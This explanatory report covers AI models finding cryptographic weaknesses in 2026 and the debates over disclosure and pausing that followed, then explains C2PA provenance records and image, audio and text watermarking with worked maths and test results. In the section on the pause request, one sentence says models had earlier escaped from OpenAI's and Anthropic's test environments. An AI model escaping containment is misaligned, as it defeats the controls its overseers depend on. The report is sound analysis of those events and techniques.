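A developer warned about a jailbreak can repair its own model. A weakness in the mathematics of encryption is much harder to deal with, because banks, governments and websites around the world depend on the same few algorithms. Each has to switch to a new algorithm, which can take years, and anyone who learns of the weakness in the meantime can try to exploit it. Even naming the affected algorithm could help other researchers find the weakness.

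AI companies faced this problem three times in the second half of 2026, and each time they disclosed a different amount.

| Discovery | Was the affected system in use? | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in HAWK, July | No, it was a candidate for a future standard | The flaw itself |
| New attack on lattice cryptography, November | Yes, but the attack was impractical at the key sizes in use | The full papers, after two weeks of private review |
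| Weaknesses announced in December | Yes | That they existed, but not the algorithms or methods |

On 28 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had found a structural flaw in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that the discovery cut the estimated effort to break HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million (26 bits of security). The available repairs would have made HAWK too large or slow to compete, and its developers withdrew it from the US standards process the day after the disclosure. Because HAWK was not yet a standard, publishing the flaw put few people at risk, and it prevented a flawed design from being standardised.

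The November papers were about lattice cryptography, the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two new US standards meant to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find a quantum algorithm that would attack some of the underlying mathematical problems faster than earlier methods, but only for keys far larger than any in use. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reports that the company sent drafts to the US government and outside cryptographers before publishing. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* says the cryptographers received them on 16 November and Anthropic published on 30 November. The reviewers agreed that the attack would need far too much computation to break the standards in practice.

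Private review gave experts time to check the result, but news of it began to leak. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly withholding major discoveries in cryptography. The next day the journal *Nature* published an article about a rumoured breakthrough, and by the weekend people were speculating that AI had broken RSA-2048, a widely used encryption method, which the papers did not address.

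On 29 November the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who claimed to have been briefed on Anthropic's work, posted a hash of the paper's title. A hash is a short code calculated from text. It can't simply be decoded, but anyone can guess the text and check whether the guess produces the same code. According to Mowshowitz's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, somebody had recovered the title by early the next morning. Anthropic published the papers that evening.

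Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, wished that commentators had waited for the disclosure and pointed out that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break any system in use. But waiting is hard for people who think their bank accounts are at risk. More practically, Eurasia Review proposes that independent review groups issue short, dated updates that separate what they know from what must stay confidential and explain whether anyone needs to act.

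### The December disclosure

On 2 December three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement published by the NSA, they described no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the companies or the algorithms. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and five other technology companies publicly backed the government's call to adopt post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers.

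Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement published by OpenAI that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect the US post-quantum standards and had nothing to do with Anthropic's lattice papers.

The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They also began strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards matter because a model that has found a weakness once may find it again for another user, even if nobody leaks the original result.

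Telling the government first gave defenders a head start. Cloudflare, which handles a large amount of internet traffic, moved its deadline for switching to post-quantum methods from 2029 to 2027. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* also quotes Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who cited the new discovery as a reason to meet existing deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

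Those preparations also reveal information. According to Mowshowitz's timeline, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used component of current encryption. They may have had other reasons, but anyone trying to guess the secret could treat the announcement as a clue. Defenders can hardly replace an algorithm across the internet without revealing which one they are replacing, so this kind of secrecy is temporary.

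Switching to new encryption won't protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted material in the hope of reading it later. For messages already copied, keeping the weakness secret is almost the only protection left, and that protection lasts only until somebody else discovers the weakness.

### The request to pause research

VandeHei (2026) reports in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress in the mathematics relevant to encryption. The private discussions had been going on since the summer. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them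 did.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a summary on the news site Digg. In their statement of 5 December, the companies defended testing models' cryptographic abilities as a way to learn what the models can do before release and to give defenders time to act. They did not announce a pause.

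The companies drew on Shafi Goldwasser for that defence. She is a cryptographer who shared the 2012 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that when a discovery threatens systems in use, researchers should disclose it carefully and allow time for repairs. But she says they should not slow the research, because people can trust an encryption method only after experts have tried hard to break it and failed. She also argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies, and that adversaries can keep looking if American companies stop.

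Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, as the article discloses. OpenAI and Anthropic also have a stake, since a pause would restrict their work. But their experience supports the argument about containment. The two companies found weaknesses separately, which makes it more likely that a third group with similar models could do the same.

The main argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work. That risk makes Goldwasser's distinction between disclosure and research less clear, because a method stored on a company's computers can leak without anyone choosing to disclose it. Models had earlier escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments. Those were failures of a different kind, but they give some reason to doubt that either company's security is perfect.

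A pause is therefore most useful if adversaries are more likely to steal the result than to find it themselves, and least useful if they have models nearly as good. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months between open and closed models in hacking. That figure may not apply to advanced mathematics, but it suggests that a pause would give defenders months rather than many years. That could cover much of the time that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cloudflare need to change their own systems, but it would not be enough for slower organisations working towards the US and British target of early 2031.

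Stopping the research also harms defenders, who need to know how far a weakness extends before they can choose a safe replacement. Limiting the work to a small, well-protected team, as the NSA reportedly proposed, would still give defenders some of this knowledge, with less risk of theft. But fewer outside cryptographers could check the results, and in November it took outside review to distinguish a serious mathematical advance from a rumour about broken bank security.

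Sharing a weakness with the NSA carries a risk because the agency breaks other people's codes as well as protecting American systems. It could in principle exploit the weakness while others are still exposed. Its public call for a faster switch to new encryption suggests that it put defence first in this case, but foreign governments and companies still had to rely on what the Americans chose to tell them.

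The episode also tests the FMF's argument for keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting, in which the forum takes no part. The companies came forward voluntarily and were asked to stop their research. VandeHei compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. A company that expects such a response may hesitate to share its next discovery. Still, the companies did share the weaknesses in this case, and the government could not have warned anyone about them without knowing they existed.

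The companies described their reports to the government as prompt, but they are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. They may have a sound security reason, since the dates could help others work out which models made the discoveries. Withholding the dates also prevents the public from checking how long the companies waited to report.

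## Marking images, audio and video

AI companies mark images, audio and video by attaching a signed record to the file, hiding a watermark in the content, or both. A signed record can hold a detailed history but is easy to lose. A watermark is more likely to survive copying but usually carries only a short code.

### What a signed record contains

C2PA, the main standard for signed records, takes its name from the group that maintains it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Its members include AI developers, camera makers, online platforms and news organisations. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, uses the word "manifest" for each record. Suppose someone asks an AI image generator for a picture of a flooded street. The generator's software creates the manifest in five steps:

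1. It writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions. One compulsory assertion lists actions such as "created" or "edited", and a field within it identifies any work by an AI system. Optional assertions can add details such as the prompt.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that depends on every part of the data, and stores it as the other compulsory assertion. The hash ties the statements to one exact file.
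3. It lists the assertions in a single structure, the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have.
5. It embeds the finished manifest in the image file, or stores it elsewhere if the file format has no room for one.

To check the picture, a viewer's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the stored one. It then uses the signer's public key to confirm the signature, and examines the certificate that links this key to its owner, the same kind of certificate that websites use to prove their identity. The software treats the signer as trusted if the certificate traces back to an authority on C2PA's Trust List.

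According to C2PA (2025), a company that wants its product to count as conformant must sign a legal agreement and provide evidence that the product meets security requirements. The product's certificate records how secure the product is. Certificates expire, so the software can add a trusted time-stamp to show that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

The signer is normally a program or device. The core standard does not cover the identity of the person using it, although extensions can add this. Cameras can sign genuine photographs the same way generators sign artificial ones, and Google's Pixel 10 phone does so through its camera app, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Eleven Labs, And More To Adopt Google’s SynthID Watermarking Technology* (2026).

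If someone edits a signed picture in a compatible program, the program writes a new manifest and keeps the old one inside it. A collage can therefore carry a manifest for each source picture, along with any older manifests nested inside those. But the collage doesn't usually contain the original source files, so a later viewer can't recalculate their hashes. The viewer has to trust the check that the editing program made and recorded when the user added each source.

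### When the file changes

If someone makes one pixel of the flood picture slightly lighter, the picture looks the same but its hash is completely different, so the viewer's software reports that the file no longer matches its record. The software would give the same warning if the picture had been changed to show a different street, because the hash doesn't indicate how much has changed.

A screenshot creates a new file with no manifest, so the viewer's software has nothing to compare the image with and gives no warning. Most pictures online have never had a manifest, so a missing one is weak evidence of anything.

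Social media platforms often resize or recompress uploads. The hash in the original manifest then no longer matches the file, and if the platform strips the metadata, the record is lost. A platform could avoid both problems by adding a new manifest that records the resizing. C2PA acknowledges that platforms without support for the standard routinely remove or corrupt these records, so honest users lose them by accident. People can also hide a picture's origin deliberately by taking a screenshot of it.

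### Finding a lost record

A developer can guard against this loss by keeping a copy of the manifest in an online database. C2PA calls the hash a "hard binding" because any change breaks it. It also allows "soft bindings", watermarks or fingerprints that can link an altered copy of the picture to the stored manifest.

A watermark can carry an identifier for the matching database entry. Fingerprints don't require altering the image, so they also work for images in old archives. But a fingerprint search looks for near matches, and C2PA recommends that a person review the results.

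False matches, which give a picture the history of a different one, become more likely as the database grows. If an unregistered picture has a one in 10 million chance of matching any given record, it has about a 10% chance of matching at least one record in a database of a million, and about a 63% chance in a database of 10 million.

In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested fingerprints at that one-in-10-million rate. The best method found 75.5% of altered images, but its makers had trained it on data restricted to non-commercial use. The best method that a company could freely use found 65.0%.

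In a separate test on the same altered copies, the watermark or the fingerprint succeeded for 69% of images. The two failed on different copies, which is a good reason to use both. They can also interfere with each other. Adding a watermark changed one standard fingerprint, ISCC, so much that 62% of images no longer matched their originals. A developer should therefore calculate the fingerprint after adding the watermark.

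Recovery also depends on someone running the database, and C2PA runs no central one. The viewer's software must look for the right kind of mark. In September 2026, C2PA's list of soft-binding methods had 53 entries, 44 of them watermarks.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature from a trusted signer proves that the holder of a particular key made these statements about this exact file, and that nobody has changed the file or the statements since. This assumes that nobody has stolen the key. The signature does not prove that the statements are true or that the picture shows what its caption claims. C2PA makes the same point in its guide to the standard.

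A manifest can be cryptographically valid even if it falsely credits a human with an AI-generated picture, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out. An accurate statement can also mislead. If someone photographs a screen showing an AI-generated flood, the camera can correctly sign the result as a photograph.

How much to trust a signed record depends on who signed it and what they would gain by lying. A company that runs an image generator has little reason to lie when it labels an image as AI-generated, so that label is fairly safe to believe. A claim that no AI was involved deserves more suspicion, especially if the signer is unknown.

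Records can also be incomplete. If someone crops a picture in an incompatible program and then opens it in a compatible one, the new manifest may not mention the crop. Under C2PA's rules, the new signer implicitly vouches for the crop anyway. A careful news organisation might check what the crop removed, but an automatic signing program might not.

Even an incomplete record can expose some deceptions. If somebody presents an old photograph of a flood as today's news, a timestamp from five years ago shows that the picture already existed then. In its guide, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without such records. It says it doesn't want to create a two-tier system in which unsigned media always count as less trustworthy.

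### Training a watermark

Early digital watermarks altered an image's frequencies according to rules engineers had written. Most newer ones use two neural networks, an encoder that makes small changes to the image and a decoder that looks for them. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trains the two together for SynthID, its family of watermarks.

In each round of training, the encoder marks a picture. The training program then applies a random edit, such as cropping, compression or blurring, to the marked picture and to an unmarked one. The decoder has to tell which is which, and the program adjusts both networks to reduce its mistakes. In simplified notation, training tries to minimise the average of

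L(D(T(E(x))), marked) + L(D(T(x)), unmarked)

where x is the original picture, E the encoder, T the random edit, D the decoder, and L a penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises missed marks and the second penalises false alarms. Training also limits how different E(x) can look from x, since otherwise the encoder could succeed by stamping a huge logo on every picture.

The encoder learns to make changes that survive the edits, and the decoder learns to detect those changes after damage. This works only for edits that resemble those in training. JPEG compression rounds numbers off, which makes it hard to calculate how the encoder should change in response. A method called MBRS addresses this by mixing real compression with a simulated version that is easier to train on.

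A stronger watermark survives more editing but is easier to see, and a longer code is more useful but harder to recover intact. These trade-offs are hardest in pictures with large flat areas, such as simple logos, which have little detail to hide the mark in. Gowal and colleagues note that a developer can choose not to mark nearly uniform images, so some images from a company that uses watermarking may still be unmarked.

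SynthID's encoder adds the mark to finished pictures, while other methods, such as Stable Signature, build it into the image generator. Adding the mark afterwards always alters the picture slightly, but it lets Google use the same system for all its generators and run one detector instead of many. Google can later improve the decoder, but any new version still has to read the marks already in circulation, which can't be changed.

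### Missed marks and false alarms

The decoder produces a score, and the developer chooses how high the score must be before the detector reports a watermark. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more damaged watermarks but also gives more false alarms.

Suppose a watermark consists of 32 bits (ones and zeros) and the detector knows which bits to expect. If an unmarked image produces random bits, each has a 50% chance of matching. The probability that at least 28 match is

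P = [C(32, 28) + C(32, 29) + … + C(32, 32)] / 2³²

where C(32, 28) is the number of ways to choose 28 positions out of 32. That comes to 41,449 of about 4.3 billion possible patterns, so an unmarked image passes about once in 100,000 times.

The table compares this threshold with two others. The last column assumes that editing has damaged the marked image, so that the decoder reads each bit correctly only 90% of the time.

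| Matching bits required | Unmarked images that pass | Damaged marked images that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 32 | About 1 in 290 | 99.7% |
| 28 of 32 | About 1 in 100,000 | 79% |
| 32 of 32 | About 1 in 4.3 billion | 3.4% |

These false-alarm rates apply only if the detector checks for one code. If it accepts any of 1,000 codes, an unmarked image has up to 1,000 chances to match, and the rate at 28 bits rises to almost 1%. Kazempourradi and colleagues found a similar problem in TrustMark, an openly available watermark. Its built-in detector accepts any valid code, and it reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the version. They recommend testing for the expected code instead.

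Real decoders don't behave like coin tosses either. Gowal and colleagues warn that the bits from unmarked images are usually not fair and random, so a calculation like the one above can give a misleading rate. Their alternative is to run the detector on many images known to be unmarked and see how a new image compares. If n is the number of these images and m is how many of them score at least as high as the new one, they calculate

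p = (m + 1) / (n + 1)

and report a mark only if p is small enough. With 999 unmarked examples, p can never be below 0.1%, so a developer who wants a very low false-positive rate needs a very large collection. The collection also has to resemble the images that people will actually check. The same method lets a detector decline to answer when the evidence is unclear.

### Google's test of SynthID

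Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 common kinds of edit, including crops, rotations, colour filters, noise and compression, each at its most severe level. They set the detection threshold to allow a false-positive rate of 0.1%, averaged across the edits.

SynthID-O detected 99.72% of the marked images under these conditions. The next best method, Meta's Watermark Anything, detected 83.37%. The gap was largest for combinations of edits, where SynthID-O detected 98.06% and Watermark Anything detected 55.96%. With edits of random strength, which are closer to everyday use, the overall rates were 99.98% for SynthID-O and 90.62% for Watermark Anything.

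The researchers also asked people to look for visual flaws in 1,000 AI-generated images, with and without watermarks. SynthID-O added the fewest flaws. StegaStamp, an older method, was as robust or slightly more robust against some kinds of edit but added the most flaws, so robustness scores are of little use without a measure of picture quality.

This is strong evidence that SynthID-O survives ordinary editing, but the developer ran the test itself, on a partner variant. The researchers chose the edits and had built SynthID to withstand many such changes, which probably gave it an advantage over rivals on their default settings. The "worst" edits were severe versions of ordinary ones and did not include a skilled attacker's attempts to remove the mark.

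Kazempourradi and colleagues at the company Original Pictures Technologies tested only openly available methods, so they could not fill this gap. They rated one of these methods, PixelSeal, as the best balance for images and video. Google's comparison did not include PixelSeal, so neither study shows whether PixelSeal or Google's method is better.

A false-positive rate of 0.1% may also be too high for checking large numbers of images. Suppose a platform scans a million images, of which 1,000 are marked. At the rates in Google's test, the detector would find about 997 of the marked images and wrongly flag about 999 of the others, so about half of the flagged images would be unmarked. The platform could reduce false positives by raising the threshold, but it would then miss more marked images.

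### Sound and moving pictures

An audio watermark consists of small changes to the sound wave, ideally placed where louder sounds hide them from the listener. AudioSeal, which Kazempourradi and colleagues rated best for audio, has a detector trained to check each tiny slice of a recording separately for the mark. It can therefore show which part is marked, for example when someone has inserted a few AI-generated sentences into a real speech.

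AudioSeal's watermark carries a code of only 16 bits. If each bit read from an unmarked recording is as random as a coin toss, a detector that required all 16 to match would still pass about one unmarked recording in 65,536. The code alone therefore can't bring the false-positive rate down to one in a million, and AudioSeal uses a separate score to decide whether a mark is present.

A video watermark can be embedded across many frames. But video compression, which saves space by storing mainly the differences between frames, can weaken the faint changes that make up the mark. Detectors such as PixelSeal's compensate by averaging their readings over all the frames of a clip, so a signal too weak to read in one frame may become clear.

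According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), SynthID marks a video's pictures and soundtrack separately. Google's Gemini app can therefore report, for example, a mark in the sound between 10 and 20 seconds but none in the pictures, which might mean somebody has added an AI-generated voice to real footage.

The evidence for audio and video is thinner than for images. Google's published results for SynthID-O cover only still images, and the October 2026 benchmark tested watermarks on 46 audio clips and six video clips. In that benchmark, the same marked file could produce different bits on two types of processor because their software converted colours slightly differently. A mark close to the threshold might therefore pass on one machine and fail on the other.

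### Who uses SynthID

Google introduced SynthID for images in August 2023, five weeks after the White House commitments, and at first offered it only to some cloud customers. It had marked more than 10 billion pieces of content by May 2025. By October 2026 it had marked over 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio, according to International Business Times Australia's *Google Launches SynthID Detector Worldwide*.

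Other companies' adoption matters more than these totals, because a detector is of little use if most generators don't mark their output. The table shows how widespread adoption was when Google opened its public detector in October 2026.

| Company | Use of SynthID | Covered by the public detector at launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Images, video and audio from its AI products | Yes |
| OpenAI | Images since May 2026; audio since July | Yes |
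| Nvidia | Video from its Cosmos models | Yes |
| Kakao, a South Korean technology company | Adoption announced in May 2026 | Yes |
| ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices | Adoption announced in May 2026 | No |
| Apple | Images from its AI features | Not yet; Google said "soon" |

OpenAI began attaching C2PA records to its images in 2024. On 19 May 2026 it added SynthID watermarks to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its service for developers. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company uses both because the record provides detailed context and the watermark may remain after a screenshot or an upload has destroyed the record. On 31 July the company extended SynthID to supported audio.

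Anyone can verify a C2PA signature with public keys, as *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) notes. Checking a watermark, however, requires a detector, which companies usually keep on their own servers, partly because an attacker with a copy could use it to practise removing marks. The public therefore depends on whatever checking service the company provides.

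### What the public detectors report

Until October 2026, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's website could each detect only marks from their own company's tools. On 6 October, Google opened SynthID Detector to anyone with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account. It checks images, video and audio for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Search Engine Journal's *Google Opens Its SynthID Watermark Detector To The Public* quotes the site's warning: "This is not a general AI detector."

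If the detector finds no mark, it reports "Watermark not detected". The site's guidance explains that this does not entirely rule out AI (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). The file may come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID, or heavy editing may have damaged the mark. Similarly, if OpenAI's own checking tool finds neither C2PA records nor SynthID marks, it gives no definite answer about whether the image came from OpenAI.

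A positive result from the detector also does not distinguish a picture created by AI from a real photograph retouched with AI, according to Engadget's *Google's AI detection website is now available*. A politician who used AI to remove a lamp post from a real campaign photograph could get the same result as one who used it to generate a picture of an event that never happened.

Engadget's *How to use Google's SynthID AI detection website* reports that Google limits users to about 10 checks a day. The limit is meant to make it harder for them to use the detector's results to find a way of removing the mark. Google acknowledges in its guidance that, in very rare cases, the detector may find a mark in content that never had one. The Engadget article suggests that false positives should not occur, because the detector looks for a deliberate mark and not for patterns typical of AI, but the detector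 still has to classify faint signals as marks or not. Rijo notes that the documents published with the launch give no accuracy rates.

Later that month, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact reported five likely false positives. The detector had classified photographs posted by politicians as "made or edited with Google AI", although the politicians insisted that the pictures were genuine. One councillor said he had not knowingly edited his photograph, so an app may have altered it without his noticing.

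After Full Fact showed Google its findings, Google made some of the detector's verdicts less certain, and the detector now returns "Unsure" for all five pictures. This suggests that the original threshold was too low for some real photographs. Full Fact did not report how many real photographs it had checked, so the five cases can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate.

Google's checking tools in Search, Gemini and Chrome handle more than a million requests a day, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google's AI content detector now available to the public*. At that scale, even a very low false-positive rate would produce regular mistakes. If half of the requests concerned unmarked files and the detector wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of those files, it would make about five such errors a day.

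Other companies' marks require different detectors. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal, and its detection website recognises images from its latest Muse Image models but not from earlier models. Engadget cites a Reuters report that the website sometimes failed to recognise Meta's own images. Anthropic and Microsoft have also begun to watermark AI media, but neither offers the public a tool to check for the marks.

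## Watermarking text

An image watermark can make a pixel slightly lighter without anyone noticing, but a text watermark has to work with whole words. Signed metadata doesn't help much, because it doesn't carry over when people copy and paste the text. Developers therefore hide the mark in word choices that the software would otherwise leave to chance.

### How a model picks its next word

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

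Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could be "overcast" or "grey", and most readers wouldn't care which. Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and no other word is possible. Ordinary software would use a random number to choose between them.

Watermarking software instead calculates its random-looking numbers from a secret key and the last few tokens. Anyone with the key can recalculate the numbers and check whether the words in a text agree with them more often than chance would explain. This check requires only the text and the key, not the model or the user's prompt.

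### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the simplest schemes. Before each new token, the software uses the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list of equal size. In the strictest version, the model may use only green tokens. A person who doesn't know the lists would pick a green token about half the time, so the chance of writing 16 green tokens in a row is one in 65,536.

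However, a strict ban damages the text. "Barack" is nearly always followed by "Obama", but the ban would rule out "Obama" whenever it was on the red list. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a softer version, which adds a constant, δ, to the model's raw score for each green token before the software turns the scores into probabilities. This multiplies the weight of every green token by e^δ, or about 7.4 if δ is 2. If "grey" is green and "overcast" is red, the probability of "grey" rises from 40% to 83%.

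To look for the mark, the detector counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

where g is the number of green tokens and T the total number of tokens. The result shows how far the count is above the average for unmarked text, measured in standard deviations. With a threshold of z = 4, the false-positive rate is about 3 in 100,000.

Suppose that 65% of the tokens in a marked text are green. A passage of 200 tokens then has 130 green tokens and a z of about 4.2, which passes the threshold of 4. A passage of 40 tokens has 26 green tokens and a z of only 1.9. About 4% of unmarked passages of that length would score at least as high, so the detector can't safely report a mark. At this share of green tokens, z equals 0.3 × √T, so a passage needs about 178 tokens to reach the threshold.

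Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the softer version on about 500 passages of 200 tokens from a small language model, with δ set at 2. On average, almost 160 of the 200 tokens were green, and the detector found 98.4% of the passages. Most of the passages it missed were predictable, and in many the model was reproducing memorised text. When the researchers left out the most predictable quarter, the detector found every remaining passage.

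Repetition can also cause false alarms. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", the detector will count 30 green tokens in a human-written article that repeats the name 30 times. It can avoid this by counting each pair of tokens only once.

### Aaronson's proposal

The green list changes how often a model uses each word. With δ at 2, the average probability of "grey" across all possible lists rises from 40% to about 43%, because a boost raises the probability of the less likely word more than that of the most likely one. Scott Aaronson, then at OpenAI, had proposed a method in 2022 that keeps the average at exactly 40%.

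For every possible next token, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to calculate a number r between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the largest value of r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave that token. If r is 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.7 for "grey", the values are 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.31 and 0.7^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so the software writes "grey".

This strange-looking formula preserves the odds. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that r^(1/p) is below some value x is x^p. "Overcast" wins with a value of x only if "grey" falls below x, which has probability x^0.4. Adding up the chances over all values of x gives

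P("overcast" wins) = ∫₀¹ 0.6x^(−0.4) × x^0.4 dx = 0.6

because the two powers of x cancel. They also cancel with more than two words, as long as the probabilities add up to 1. Fu (2024), in *Theory Proofs for Aaronson's LLM Water Mark Method*, shows that the scheme is essentially the same as the Gumbel-max trick, an established way of drawing random samples.

The detector recalculates r for each token in a text. The average is 0.5 in unmarked text, and would be about 0.66 in marked text if every choice were like the one between "overcast" and "grey". In practice the detector adds up −ln(1 − r), which gives more weight to values close to 1.

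In November 2022 Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, said that OpenAI had a working prototype and that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. He also explained why OpenAI might not want to store all of its model's output and search that instead of watermarking it. A search service could reveal how other people had been using the model. It would also find matches for text that anyone could have produced, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

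One drawback of Aaronson's scheme is that the software always picks the same next token when the key, the preceding tokens and the probabilities are the same. A user who asks for a second version of an answer may therefore get the first one again.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's method, SynthID-Text, keeps some randomness in how it chooses the next token. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as a knockout tournament between possible tokens.

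The software uses the key and the last four tokens to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1. It then draws candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times, and pairs them off. The candidate with the higher score wins each match, and the software settles ties at random. The winners go on to the next round, which uses a new set of scores, until one token is left.

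The table shows a tournament of a single round, with two candidates.

| Candidates drawn | Probability | Winner | Winner's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overcast" twice | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | "Overcast" | 0.5 |
| "Grey" twice | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | "Grey" | 0.5 |
| One of each | 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 | Each word half the time | 0.75 |

In the last row, each word wins half the time because the key is equally likely to favour either. Averaged over all possible keys, "overcast" therefore wins with probability 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.6 and "grey" with probability 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.4, so the odds haven't changed.

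The average score of the chosen word has changed, though. If both candidates are the same word, its score averages 0.5. If they differ, the winner scores 0 only when both words score 0, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average is 0.75. Overall, the chosen word scores 0.52 × 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.75 = 0.62 on average. For any set of probabilities, the formula is

average score = 1/2 + (1 − Σp²)/4

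where Σp² is the sum of the squared probabilities, or the chance that both candidates are the same word. Someone without the key sees ordinary text, while the detector sees scores that average more than 0.5.

The same formula explains why facts and computer code carry little signal. Anthropic's example is the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, in which only one word can follow "Principia". If the model gives the right word a probability of 0.99 and some other word 0.01, the average score is only 0.505. With one round per token, a text of choices like the one between "overcast" and "grey" would typically reach z = 4 after about 280 tokens, while a text of choices as one-sided as the Newton title would need about 163,000.

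Each extra round adds evidence, but less than the one before. In the weather example, the average score falls from 0.62 in the first round to about 0.606 in the second, because the first round has already reduced the uncertainty between the two words. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. They found that marked text was easier to detect with SynthID-Text than with Aaronson's scheme at the same length, and that the advantage was largest on predictable text. On a small Google model, the tournament slowed text generation by only 0.57%.

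Predictable text may become a bigger problem as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger, more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can also reduce variety. Researchers are looking for ways to get more signal from the choices that remain. *TTMark* (2026), for example, describes a scheme that marks tokens in pairs, so it can use uncertainty about the second token even when the first is almost fixed.

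### The 200-token threshold

According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), companies that follow the European Union's voluntary Transparency Code must watermark free-form text only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. A watermark alone is enough for such text, which can't carry metadata.

The threshold is reasonable given the green-list calculation, in which a 40-token passage fell well short and a 200-token passage narrowly passed. But a 200-token passage may still go undetected, because the signal also depends on how predictable the text is and how strongly the software marks it.

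OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, also uses a secret key to influence word choice. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI To Add Invisible Watermarks To Text Generated By ChatGPT And Codex* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, with a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found about 80% of marked 200-token passages and about 95% of marked 400-token passages. Those figures are for subjects such as psychology, according to Antena 3's *Textele scrise cu ChatGPT vor avea un watermark invizibil*, a Romanian news report. The detector did much worse on mathematics.

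A false-positive rate of 1% is also about 300 times the rate that Kirchenbauer and colleagues allowed. A university that checked 10,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 100 of them. With a stricter threshold, the detector would miss more than a fifth of watermarked 200-token passages. The green-list method produced fewer false positives and missed fewer passages in 2023, but it was tested on a much older model and it alters the model's token probabilities.

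### Three companies' choices

Google was the first company to watermark a chatbot's text on a large scale, as far as Dathathri and colleagues know. It has marked Gemini's responses since 2024, before any EU law required it to. Google's public detector doesn't check text, so a teacher can't use it to check a suspicious essay.

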